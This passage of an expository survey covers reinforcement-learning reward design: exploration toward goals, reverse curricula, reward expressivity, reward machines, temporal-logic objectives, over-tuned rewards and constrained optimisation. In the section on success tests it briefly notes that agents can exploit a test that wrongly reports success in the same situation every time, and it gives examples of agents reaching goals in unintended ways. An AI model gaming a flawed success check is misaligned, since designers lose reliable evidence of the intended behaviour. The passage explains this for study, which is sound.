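Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of visited states falls to zero under simplified conditions, including a fixed representation of the goal. They also tested the explanation on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. An agent that stored a short list of numbers for each state explored well, even without a neural network. An agent that instead stored a separate similarity value for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience. As in the bit-flipping task, the agent benefits when what it learns about one state carries over to others.

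The explanation does not guarantee fast learning. In the worst case, the agent might have to rule out the entire state space before finding the goal, though Bastankhah and colleagues did not see this happen in practice. Exploration can also stall. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an impossible goal, the agent seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck, and left a fair number of states unexplored.

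### Teams, deeper networks and subgoals

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied single-goal training to teams of units in a simplified version of the video game *StarCraft*. The goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. For comparison, two standard algorithms received a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. In four of the five main scenarios, only the team trained on the goal ever won. In the fifth, it won about three times as often as the better standard algorithm. In one scenario, before their first victory, the units trained on the goal fled to the edge of the map, then learned to stand still and shoot.

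Some of this advantage may come from how the researchers described the goal. If a team reduces the enemies' total health from 100 to 60, the algorithm can treat the attempt as a success at reaching 60, so the team can learn to do damage before it ever wins. The competing algorithms didn't get this information. Nimonkar and colleagues report that their method is not overly sensitive to simplifying the goal in this way, and they don't claim it beats well-designed rewards.

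The agents in *StarCraft* and in Liu and colleagues' experiments pursued one goal. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents on many goals and varied the depth of their neural networks. Agents with 64 layers spent 2 to 5 times as long near their goals as agents with the usual 4 layers in robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as long in some tasks with a simulated human body.

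In one maze, the agent first had to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, the same mistake that leaves an agent stuck in a dead end when its reward is based on distance. The 64-layer network's values followed the actual route. But a deep network could not make up for poor exploration. A deep network that learned only from experience collected by a shallow network did about as badly as the shallow one.

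Eysenbach co-wrote the original paper and all three of these 2025 papers, so they extend the single-goal result without confirming it independently. Agents that don't use contrastive learning may still need intermediate goals. Liu and colleagues found that pursuing only the hard goal worked well with contrastive learning but not with the other algorithms they tried. SIERL, the 2026 method from Sotirchos and colleagues that gives the agent subgoals at the edge of familiar territory, uses goal-conditioned learning with hindsight replay, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the single-goal result.

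### Starting near the goal

A designer can start the agent closer to the goal instead of helping it travel further. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) train the agent first from states next to the goal and then from states further and further away. By the time it starts from a distant state, it already knows how to reach the goal from the states in between.

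In the 20-step corridor, the agent could begin at position 19, where a random choice reaches the far end half the time. After a success there, it could begin at position 18, and so on back to the start. If each wrong action ends the attempt and one success at each position teaches the agent the right action, it needs about 40 attempts and 230 steps in total, instead of the millions of steps that random exploration takes from the start.

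Florensa and colleagues' algorithm finds new starting states by taking short random walks from starting states where the agent has earned some reward but still needs practice. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of such methods, explains that the algorithm keeps only the states whose estimated return lies between a minimum and a maximum. The agent has too little success to learn from in states below the minimum and little left to learn in states above the maximum.

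The corridor also shows how this method can fail. From position 19, one action leads to the far end and the other all the way back to the start, so a random walk never produces position 18. If a wrong action moved the agent back by only one position, the method would work. It therefore suits tasks in which the agent can move away from the goal in small steps, such as sliding a block out of place, but is less suitable when the last steps are hard to undo, as with breaking an egg.

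The designer also needs to know a state that satisfies the goal and be able to place the agent in or near it. On a real robot, someone may have to set up the scene again for every attempt. Hindsight replay requires no control over where episodes start, which Andrychowicz and colleagues count as an advantage.

Even when resets are possible, a biased choice of starting states can make the policy overfit to those states or slow the expansion away from the goal, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*. To address this, they train several agents at once and periodically exchange the agents' value networks.

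### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration, a recording of someone completing the task, can supply the starting states directly. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) describes a method much like Salimans and Chen's for *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a reverse curriculum whose stages come from such recordings. Because the recording runs forwards, this works even where the agent can't move backwards from the goal. A single recording of a walk down the corridor contains every position from the start to 19.

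Sometimes one recorded state is enough to make a task trainable. Andrychowicz and colleagues could not at first train an agent on the pick-and-place task, even with hindsight replay. Training worked when they started half the episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper was already holding the box. They later found this state unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air, presumably because the agent could push the box to the easier targets on the table.

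Using a recording this way still requires resets. An agent can also learn by imitating the recorded actions, which doesn't require them. Unlike learning from reward alone, both approaches need someone who can perform the task.

### What a success test can get wrong

Goal-conditioned learning works best when the designer can describe success as a state. Liu and colleagues give the examples of growing a certain type of cell, making a particular molecule and reaching the last room of a video game. But running as fast as possible has no such state unless the designer picks a speed. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be clear how to specify a task as a goal.

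An agent with a clear goal still needs a way to tell whether it has reached it. A program can read a box's position directly from a simulator, but the shape of a rope has no equally simple measurement. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) therefore gave a robot a picture of the goal and asked which kind of error in the success test does more harm.

In one experiment, a robot arm was trained to reach a point, and some results of the test for whether it had succeeded were randomly changed. The agent still learned when the test missed a large share of its successes, but its performance dropped sharply as the test reported more successes that hadn't happened. A missed success only slows learning, provided that other successes are detected, whereas a false one encourages the agent to return to the wrong place.

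Lin and colleagues therefore counted only an exact match with the goal picture as success. This would normally be useless because a camera almost never takes the same picture twice. Hindsight replay solves this by replacing the goal in some training examples with the picture the robot has just taken, which makes them exact matches. About 45% of the training examples were matches of this kind. With this method, the robot learned to push a rope into a given shape using colour and depth images.

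Exact matching rules out false successes only if each picture corresponds to a single state. A single ordinary camera might show the same picture whether a gripper is holding a block or hovering in front of it. The errors in Lin and colleagues' test were also random, so the agent couldn't seek them out. If a test gives a false success in the same situation every time, an agent can learn to create that situation.

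Contrastive learning has no explicit success test, but its learned representations can mislead the agent in a similar way. Bastankhah and colleagues altered the representations so that a patch of floor in one room of a maze looked like the goal. The agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured to the patch, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal.

A success test can also be accurate and still accept behaviour the designer would reject. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a simulated human with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with a 16-layer network walked there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over a wall instead of going round it. In Liu and colleagues' block task, the robot learned in one training run to push the block against the side of the bin and flick it across, and in another to lift the block and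 drop it gently. Both behaviours reached the given goal, so a designer who wants the gentle one has to specify it separately, for example through a reward that depends on how hard the block lands.

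## Can every goal or scenario be written as a reward function?

A reward for setting a block down gently is easy to write because it depends on a single moment, the landing. Other scenarios depend on how events at different times are related. A robot may have to fetch a key before it opens a door, or keep going in whichever direction it first chose. A designer needs to know whether any reward function can express such a scenario before asking whether an agent can learn from that reward.

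### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total reward an agent receives over time, where the reward is a "scalar signal" (a single number rather than a list).

The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains that if he was right, and every goal comes down to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) makes a related claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.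 Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in a reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*.

A common objection is that designers usually have several aims. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that should be safe, punctual and economical. A single reward can combine the three only by fixing the trade-offs between them, such as how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a given risk of a crash. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject goals that cannot be compared or that have no common measure. As Murphy notes, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, so researchers have tried to define the phrase exactly.

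### Three definitions of a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through reward alone. Alice can define her task in one of three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return from the start than every policy outside it. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal returns.
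- **A ranking of policies.** Alice may consider some policies excellent, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- **A ranking of trajectories.** A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could rank reaching the goal safely within 30 steps above everything else, for example.

The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three definitions of a task includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

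One of their examples is an agent in a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. A smaller example shows why a reward function fails here. Suppose a circular track has two stations, North and South, on opposite sides. The agent can leave each station clockwise or anticlockwise, and either way leads to the other station. The designer wants the agent to keep circling in the same direction, whichever it is. The state is the agent's current station.

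Let n₊ and n₋ be the rewards for leaving North clockwise and anticlockwise, and s₊ and s₋ the same for South. The agent starts at North.

| Choice at North | Choice at South | Result | Discounted reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Clockwise | Circles clockwise | n₊ + γs₊ |
| Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | Circles anticlockwise | n₋ + γs₋ |
| Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Goes back and forth on one half | n₊ + γs₋ |
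| Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Goes back and forth on the other half | n₋ + γs₊ |

Circling clockwise must earn more than going clockwise from North and anticlockwise from South, so s₊ > s₋. Circling anticlockwise must earn more than going anticlockwise from North and clockwise from South, so s₋ > s₊. No choice of rewards and discount factor can satisfy both inequalities. The designer wants the agent's choice at South to depend on how it got there, but a Markov reward for leaving South in a given direction is the same whichever way the agent arrived.

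Abel and colleagues also describe a less troubling failure, in which the designer cares what the policy would do in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can favour one of two policies that differ only in that state, but the designer loses little because the agent behaves the same way under both.

### Checking whether a reward exists

For a finite environment that the designer knows completely, Abel and colleagues found an efficient way to tell whether a suitable reward exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of every reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent collects it. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For a set of acceptable policies in the strict sense, the procedure is:

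1. Calculate the expected discounted visits for each acceptable policy, and for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns and to beat the others by at least ε.
3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, using linear programming, a standard method for such problems.

If the largest ε is above zero, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. For the two stations, the inequalities force ε to be zero or less. Comparing only policies that differ in a single state is enough because a policy in a Markov decision process is optimal if no single-state change improves it.

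Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every condition, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, although designers don't choose their tasks at random.

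Another experiment used a grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent's moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A Q-learning agent quickly learned one of them from a reward computed for the task. With an ordinary reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, the agent learned slightly different behaviour. Computing the first reward required a full description of the environment and of the desired policies. That reward may also not transfer to another environment, since a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward expresses it in both.

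### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects which history occurs, the preferences must also cover prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. Bowling and colleagues list five axioms, the first four of which come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

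| Axiom | What it requires | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or both are equally good | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A limit on how often an event may occur |
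| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Ranking safety above speed however small the difference in safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 | "Always move in the same direction" |

The first four axioms guarantee that the designer can assign each complete history a number, its utility, and rank prospects by expected utility. The reward for each step could then be the increase in utility since the previous step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom makes it Markov, because the utility of a step t followed by a history h then has the form

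u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the discounted return, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

The two stations violate the fifth axiom, under which adding a first step may shrink or remove the difference between two continuations but must not reverse their order. Here the order does reverse, because the better continuation is whichever direction the agent has just gone, clockwise or anticlockwise.

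A limit on frequency violates independence. Suppose a robot may cross forbidden terrain in at most 10% of episodes. The designer prefers a slow plan that never crosses it to a fast plan that crosses it in 20% of episodes, because the fast plan breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each episode. On tails it follows the original plan, whether fast or slow, and on heads it follows a second slow plan that also never crosses the terrain. With the coin toss, the fast plan leads to crossings in only 10% of episodes, so it meets the limit and the designer prefers it for its speed. The preference has reversed, even though both plans were combined with the same alternative in the same way.

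Real people often violate these axioms in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have consistent goals and still pursue them inconsistently. This reply answers an objection about human behaviour, but it doesn't help a designer whose actual requirement is a limit of 10%.

Some researchers propose using several rewards instead of one. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic (non-random) policies, there is a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the two stations, a designer could require that the agent leave North clockwise exactly as often as it leaves South clockwise. Both circular policies pass this test, and both back-and-forth policies fail. However, an agent that picks its direction by coin toss at every station also passes on average, so the guarantee does not extend to random policies.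 Bowling and colleagues add that the extra expressive power always comes from giving up at least one axiom.

### What memory can repair

The designer of the circular track can solve the problem by adding the direction of the last move to the state. A reward of 1 for every move in the same direction as the last one is then Markov. With γ = 0.99, circling in either direction has a return of 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99, while going back and forth has a return of 0. The agent also needs to know the direction of its last move. Otherwise the same action at the same station would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason it could observe.

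Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus a penalty proportional to the variance of that total. If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first reward to follow it.

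Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to the fifth axiom and note that a larger state overcomes it. A reward for a total of exactly 1 would produce the right policy, but it would not reproduce all of the designer's preferences, because a penalty on variance also violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 is better than a guaranteed total of 1, yet with a penalty of 3 times the variance, an even chance of 2 or 1 scores 0.75, which is worse than a guaranteed 1.

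A designer could avoid problems of memory by letting the reward depend on the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions, there are about a million sequences of 20 actions. Usually only a small part of the past matters, such as whether the agent has the key.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a compact way of recording that part. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that sits alongside the environment. It consists of:

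- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state and possibly some final states
- a rule that gives the next machine state, based on the current one and on events such as "the agent has reached the key"
- a rule that gives the reward function for each machine state

In a simple reward machine, each transition just gives a number. Suppose the task is "fetch the key, then open the door, and never cross the wet floor", and the door opens for any agent that arrives with the key.

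| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Agent steps on the wet floor | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| No key | Agent reaches the key | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Anything else, including reaching the door | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Agent steps on the wet floor | Failed (episode ends) | 0 |
| Has key | Agent reaches the door | Done (episode ends) | 1 |
| Has key | Anything else | Has key | 0 |

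The reward for reaching the door depends on the past, so it isn't Markov if the state is only the agent's position. If the state also includes the machine state, the reward is Markov and standard algorithms can learn from it.

Reward machines can express sequences, alternatives, loops and conditions. They have finitely many states, so they cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, a machine can reward the third visit to a room, but it cannot compare the number of visits to two rooms if episodes can be arbitrarily long.

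This reward machine also weakens the word "never", because stepping on the wet floor only loses the agent a reward, and the agent can trade the risk of that loss against time. If a risky route takes 20 steps with a 5% chance of slipping onto the wet floor, and a safe route takes 30, then with γ = 0.99 the risky route has an expected return of 0.95 × 0.99¹⁹, or 0.785, and the safe one 0.99²⁹, or 0.747. The best policy therefore takes the risky route. Without discounting, the safe route would be better, with a return of 1 against 0.95.

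The designer can instead enforce the requirement outside the reward. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, considers a robot that tends to break down if it turns right twice in a row. A supervisor, another small machine of this kind, tracks the robot's moves and blocks any right turn that immediately follows another. The robot can still try a right turn in every place it can reach by some other move, so Q-learning may still find the best policy for the original task. Chen gives an exact condition for this, but checking it requires a known environment without randomness. The learned policy is the best one without the restriction, so the robot may turn right twice in a row if the designer later removes the supervisor.

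### Why the reward may still be sparse

The reward machine for the key and the door specifies the whole scenario, but its only reward comes at the end. If an agent acting at random reaches the key without stepping on the wet floor in 1 of every 100 episodes, and then reaches the door in 1 of every 100 of those, it earns its first reward after about 10,000 episodes.

The agent can do better if the training algorithm has access to the machine's rules. For each step the agent takes, Toro Icarte and colleagues' main method works out what would have happened in every other machine state. When an agent without the key reaches the door, the algorithm also stores the step as if the agent had the key, with a reward of 1. As in hindsight replay, the failed attempt becomes a useful example, so the agent can learn the way to the door before it has ever found the key. Q-learning with a table of values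 still converges to the optimal policy with this method if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The additional examples help more on some tasks than others. Toro Icarte and colleagues had the simulated HalfCheetah robot run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 per lap and a small penalty for using its joints forcefully. A standard algorithm for continuous actions was no better than random after 30 million steps, but it averaged nine laps per episode with the additional examples. In a second task, the robot had to pass a row of markers and received the 1,000 reward only at the last one. The additional examples helped in only some runs, because reaching any earlier marker would have earned nothing in any machine state.

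A different method solved the second task reliably. It trains a separate policy for each transition in the machine, with a bonus for completing that transition. A higher-level policy chooses among them. But each separate policy ignores what comes next. In the lap task, the robot ran past each turning point at full speed and completed only about six laps. If the building had two keys, such an agent might fetch the nearer one even if the other were on the way to the door.

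Toro Icarte and colleagues also derive a shaping potential from the machine. With γ = 0.9, their formula gives a potential of −0.9 before the agent has the key, −1 afterwards and 0 in both final states. Stepping on the wet floor then brings an immediate shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. The shaping theorem guarantees that the optimal policy is unchanged, but early in training this reward makes failure look attractive. With the opposite sign, the potential would estimate future reward, and stepping on the wet floor would bring a shaping reward of −0.9 or −1.0. In their experiments, shaping helped Q-learning in grid worlds but not in tasks with continuous states.

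A task with a small machine can still be hard. Malegaonkar and colleagues use the term "structural sparsity" for cases where a machine can reproduce the return without recording the history the agent needs. In their invisible-path task, the agent has to remember where the path runs, but a reward for success depends only on whether the agent has arrived.

### Goals in temporal logic

Designers can also state a scenario as a logical formula and leave out rewards altogether. Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists first used to verify systems, adds a few operators to ordinary logic. X means "at the next step", F "eventually", G "always" and U "until". The task with the key becomes

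F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬wet

In words, the agent eventually reaches the key, then eventually reaches the door, and is never on the wet floor. The agent should maximise the probability that its infinite trajectory satisfies the formula. The designer doesn't have to weigh rewards against each other or choose a discount factor.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) investigated whether an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn such goals. They used a standard guarantee, which requires the algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Both conditions must hold in every environment.

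They prove that this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth or falsity can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. For example, "the light is on for the next two steps" is finitary. "Eventually reach the door" is not, because however long the agent has failed to reach the door, it might still succeed. "Never step on the wet floor" isn't finitary either, because however long the agent has avoided the wet floor, it might still step on it later.

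Two environments show why. In both, the agent starts in a waiting room and has two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays there. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal. An agent that always takes the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always takes the wrong action never does.

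Until the agent has left the waiting room at least once, it has no information about which environment it is in, so it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that a reliable algorithm needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

steps. For a failure probability of 10%, that is about 1,600 steps if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of steps is enough for every environment. Tests of existing algorithms agreed with this, since they needed more and more steps as p fell.

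Discounted reward avoids this difficulty by making the distant future less important. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the right action is worth

p/(1 − γ(1 − p))

For p = 0.001, that is about 0.09, and for p = 0.000001, it is about 0.0001. An agent that picks the wrong action in the second case is within 0.0001 of the best possible return, so its policy satisfies any guarantee with a larger tolerance. Under the temporal logic objective, the same action makes the agent certain to fail, when the right action would have made it certain to succeed.

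### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Yang and colleagues group the responses by which part of the guarantee each one gives up. The simplest response is to add a deadline, such as opening the door within 200 steps, which makes the formula finitary. This suits many practical tasks, but it changes which policies count as good. If p is one in a million, even the best policy meets that deadline only about once in 5,000 attempts.

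An algorithm can instead report how good its policy is guaranteed to be when the available time runs out. Ashok and colleagues proposed such an algorithm in 2019 for "eventually" goals. The error it reports can be as large as 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

Prior knowledge about the environment can restore a guarantee. Brázdil and colleagues assumed in 2014 that the designer knows a lower limit on all transition probabilities. If p in the waiting room is known to be at least 0.001, we can estimate roughly how long the agent may have to wait before it learns something. The assumption is reasonable for a simulator with known rules but hard to justify for a building full of people.

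Another group of methods changes the meaning of the operators. In Littman and colleagues' 2017 geometric version of the logic, each operator expires after a random time, much as discounting gives later rewards less weight. Other methods add a parameter and approach the original formula as that parameter nears its limit. Yang and colleagues expect these versions to be learnable for any fixed parameter value. For some of the methods, a particular value gives the best policy for the original formula, but finding that value requires knowing the transition probabilities.

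### Expressible but not learnable

The obstacle in the waiting room also arises when the goal is written as a reward function instead of in logic. A designer can express "eventually reach the goal" as a Markov reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected return equals the probability of ever arriving, so this reward function captures the goal exactly. Yang and colleagues' argument applies to it unchanged, so no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of steps.

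To learn a task from reward, an agent needs a reward function that expresses it, but having one doesn't ensure that the agent can learn the task. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning out of their analysis. Even a guarantee that some algorithm can learn a task efficiently is little evidence that the designer's algorithm will. In the 20-step corridor, the episode limit makes the goal finitary and the reward expresses it correctly, yet random exploration still takes millions of steps to find the goal.

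## How reliably can designers tune a reward to get the behaviour they want?

Even when a reward function can express a task, the designer still has to find it, and most do so by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their most recent reward this way. They also cite *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Knox and others in which every publication covered had used trial and error. Rewards designed this way are likely to change which policy is best, because they usually lack the guarantee against this that potential-based shaping provides.

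### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error usually test it with one algorithm and a few settings. Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward that works under those conditions also works under others. They call a reward overfit if it beats another reward under the conditions the designer tried but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

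The test task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger expresses the task exactly. A designer who wants the agent to learn faster can instead set a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, for example by giving the agent some reward when it has drunk but is still hungry.

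Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each number in the reward function and discarded the combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

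To see how typical this was, Booth and colleagues ranked all the reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12 across different discount factors, and 0.11 between two learning rates. The discount factor is part of the goal, so changing it can change the best policy as well as the speed of learning. The learning rate has no effect on the best policy, yet changing it changed the ranking about as much.

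Switching algorithms had a similar effect. With 107 reward functions written by human experts, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In one case, which Booth and colleagues picked because it was the most extreme, agents trained with one algorithm spent about 232,000 of a million steps without hunger, while agents trained with another on the same reward spent 107 steps. When they repeated it 30 times, the gap shrank to about 139,000 steps against 15,000. For two of the four algorithms, the best of all these rewards was the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

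This also makes published comparisons harder to trust. If performance drops when a researcher removes one component of an algorithm, the component may be useful, or someone may have tuned the reward with it in place.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues collected the 107 reward functions by observing 30 people who had done research with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Of these, 17 were doctoral students, 5 were research master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 worked on a 4 by 4 one.

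The participants could have submitted the plain reward for not being hungry, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of them added something to it. They tried about four reward functions each.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward with value iteration, which uses a full description of the environment, so bad luck in training could not affect the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The participants knew that the positions would vary, so the 16 rewards (53%) that failed in the second layout did not correctly express the task.

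One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and having drunk matters more than having eaten. They set the reward to 1 for the best condition, −1 for the worst, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry. Each number looks sensible on its own, but together they can make never eating the best policy. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent stays free of thirst on the way to the food and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It then eats for about ten steps, earning 10, and walks back hungry and thirsty, losing 9. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas standing at the water and drinking earns roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per step.

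Booth and colleagues consider the main cause of the invalid rewards to be that people tend to use reward to grade the present moment, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. In their recordings, 83% of participants weighed how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

They also report that 68% of participants overfit their rewards, counting only the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. This figure is less solid than the 53% because the criterion for overfitting is fairly easy to meet. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if any reward the participant had discarded did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Some of the differences were very large, though. A deep Q-network achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger using a reward that one participant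 discarded, but about 1,000 using the reward that participant submitted.

An engineer with months to tune the reward would probably do better than a student with an hour. But few real tasks are as simple as this one, where the reward consisted of four numbers and everyone knew exactly how to measure success.

### Searching for penalty weights

A more systematic designer could let a computer try many versions of the reward. Roy and colleagues did this with their navigation task, which requires the agent to look at a marker 90% of the time and to avoid lava and energy loss 99% of the time. They used the reward

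R′ = R − w₁ · [not looking] − w₂ · [in lava] − w₃ · [out of energy]

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true at that step and 0 if it isn't. R is 1 for reaching the goal, plus a small reward for getting closer. For each weight they tried seven values, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale, and they trained one agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

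| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | All 7 met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Look at the marker, avoid lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the task well |
| Look at the marker, avoid lava, keep energy up | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, so almost any penalty for not looking works. Lava is often in the way, so the agent walks through it if the penalty is too low and neglects the goal if the penalty is too high. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 for not looking and 2 for lava, and 0.25 for not looking and 1 for lava. The lava penalty was 20 times the looking penalty in the first pair and 4 times in the second, so the designer had no obvious ratio to guess from.

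A finer grid or a better search method might have found weights that work for all three requirements, and some of the 343 agents might have succeeded with longer training. But the search had already used about a billion steps. With five requirements, a grid that also tried seven values per weight would need 16,807 runs.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

A penalty subtracts reward for each violation, whereas the designer wants to limit how often violations happen. Suppose a robot can take a fast route with a return of 1.0 that puts it in lava 5% of the time, or an equally long safe route with a return of 0.8 and no lava. The limit is 1%. If the penalty is w times the share of time in lava, the fast route scores 1 − 0.05w, which equals the safe route's 0.8 when w is 4. The best policy always takes the fast route and breaks the limit if w is lower than 4, and always takes the safe route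 if w is higher. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route in one episode out of five, for an average return of 0.84, but no fixed weight makes it score higher than both of the other policies.

Roy and colleagues therefore use a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that keeps the limits separate from the reward. The agent should maximise its expected return J(π) while each expected cost Cₖ(π) stays at or below a limit dₖ. The usual way to train such an agent is to combine everything into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

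L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

The weights λₖ, called multipliers, can't be negative. Training alternates between two updates. The agent's policy changes so as to increase L, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with λₖ as the penalty for cost k. Then each multiplier changes according to how far the agent is from the limit:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (Cₖ(π) − dₖ))

where η is a small step size. If the robot spends 5% of its time in lava and the limit is 1%, the penalty for lava rises. Once the robot avoids lava entirely, the penalty falls again. In the two-route example, the multiplier ends up near 4, where the robot has no strong preference between the routes and can mix them.

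Setting a sensible limit can also be difficult. If the cost is an arbitrary quantity, such as a sum of forces, a designer may not know whether 20 is strict or lenient. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project that first had to train an agent without limits to learn what costs were typical. They avoid this by using only indicator costs, which are 1 at a step where some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.10 on not looking.

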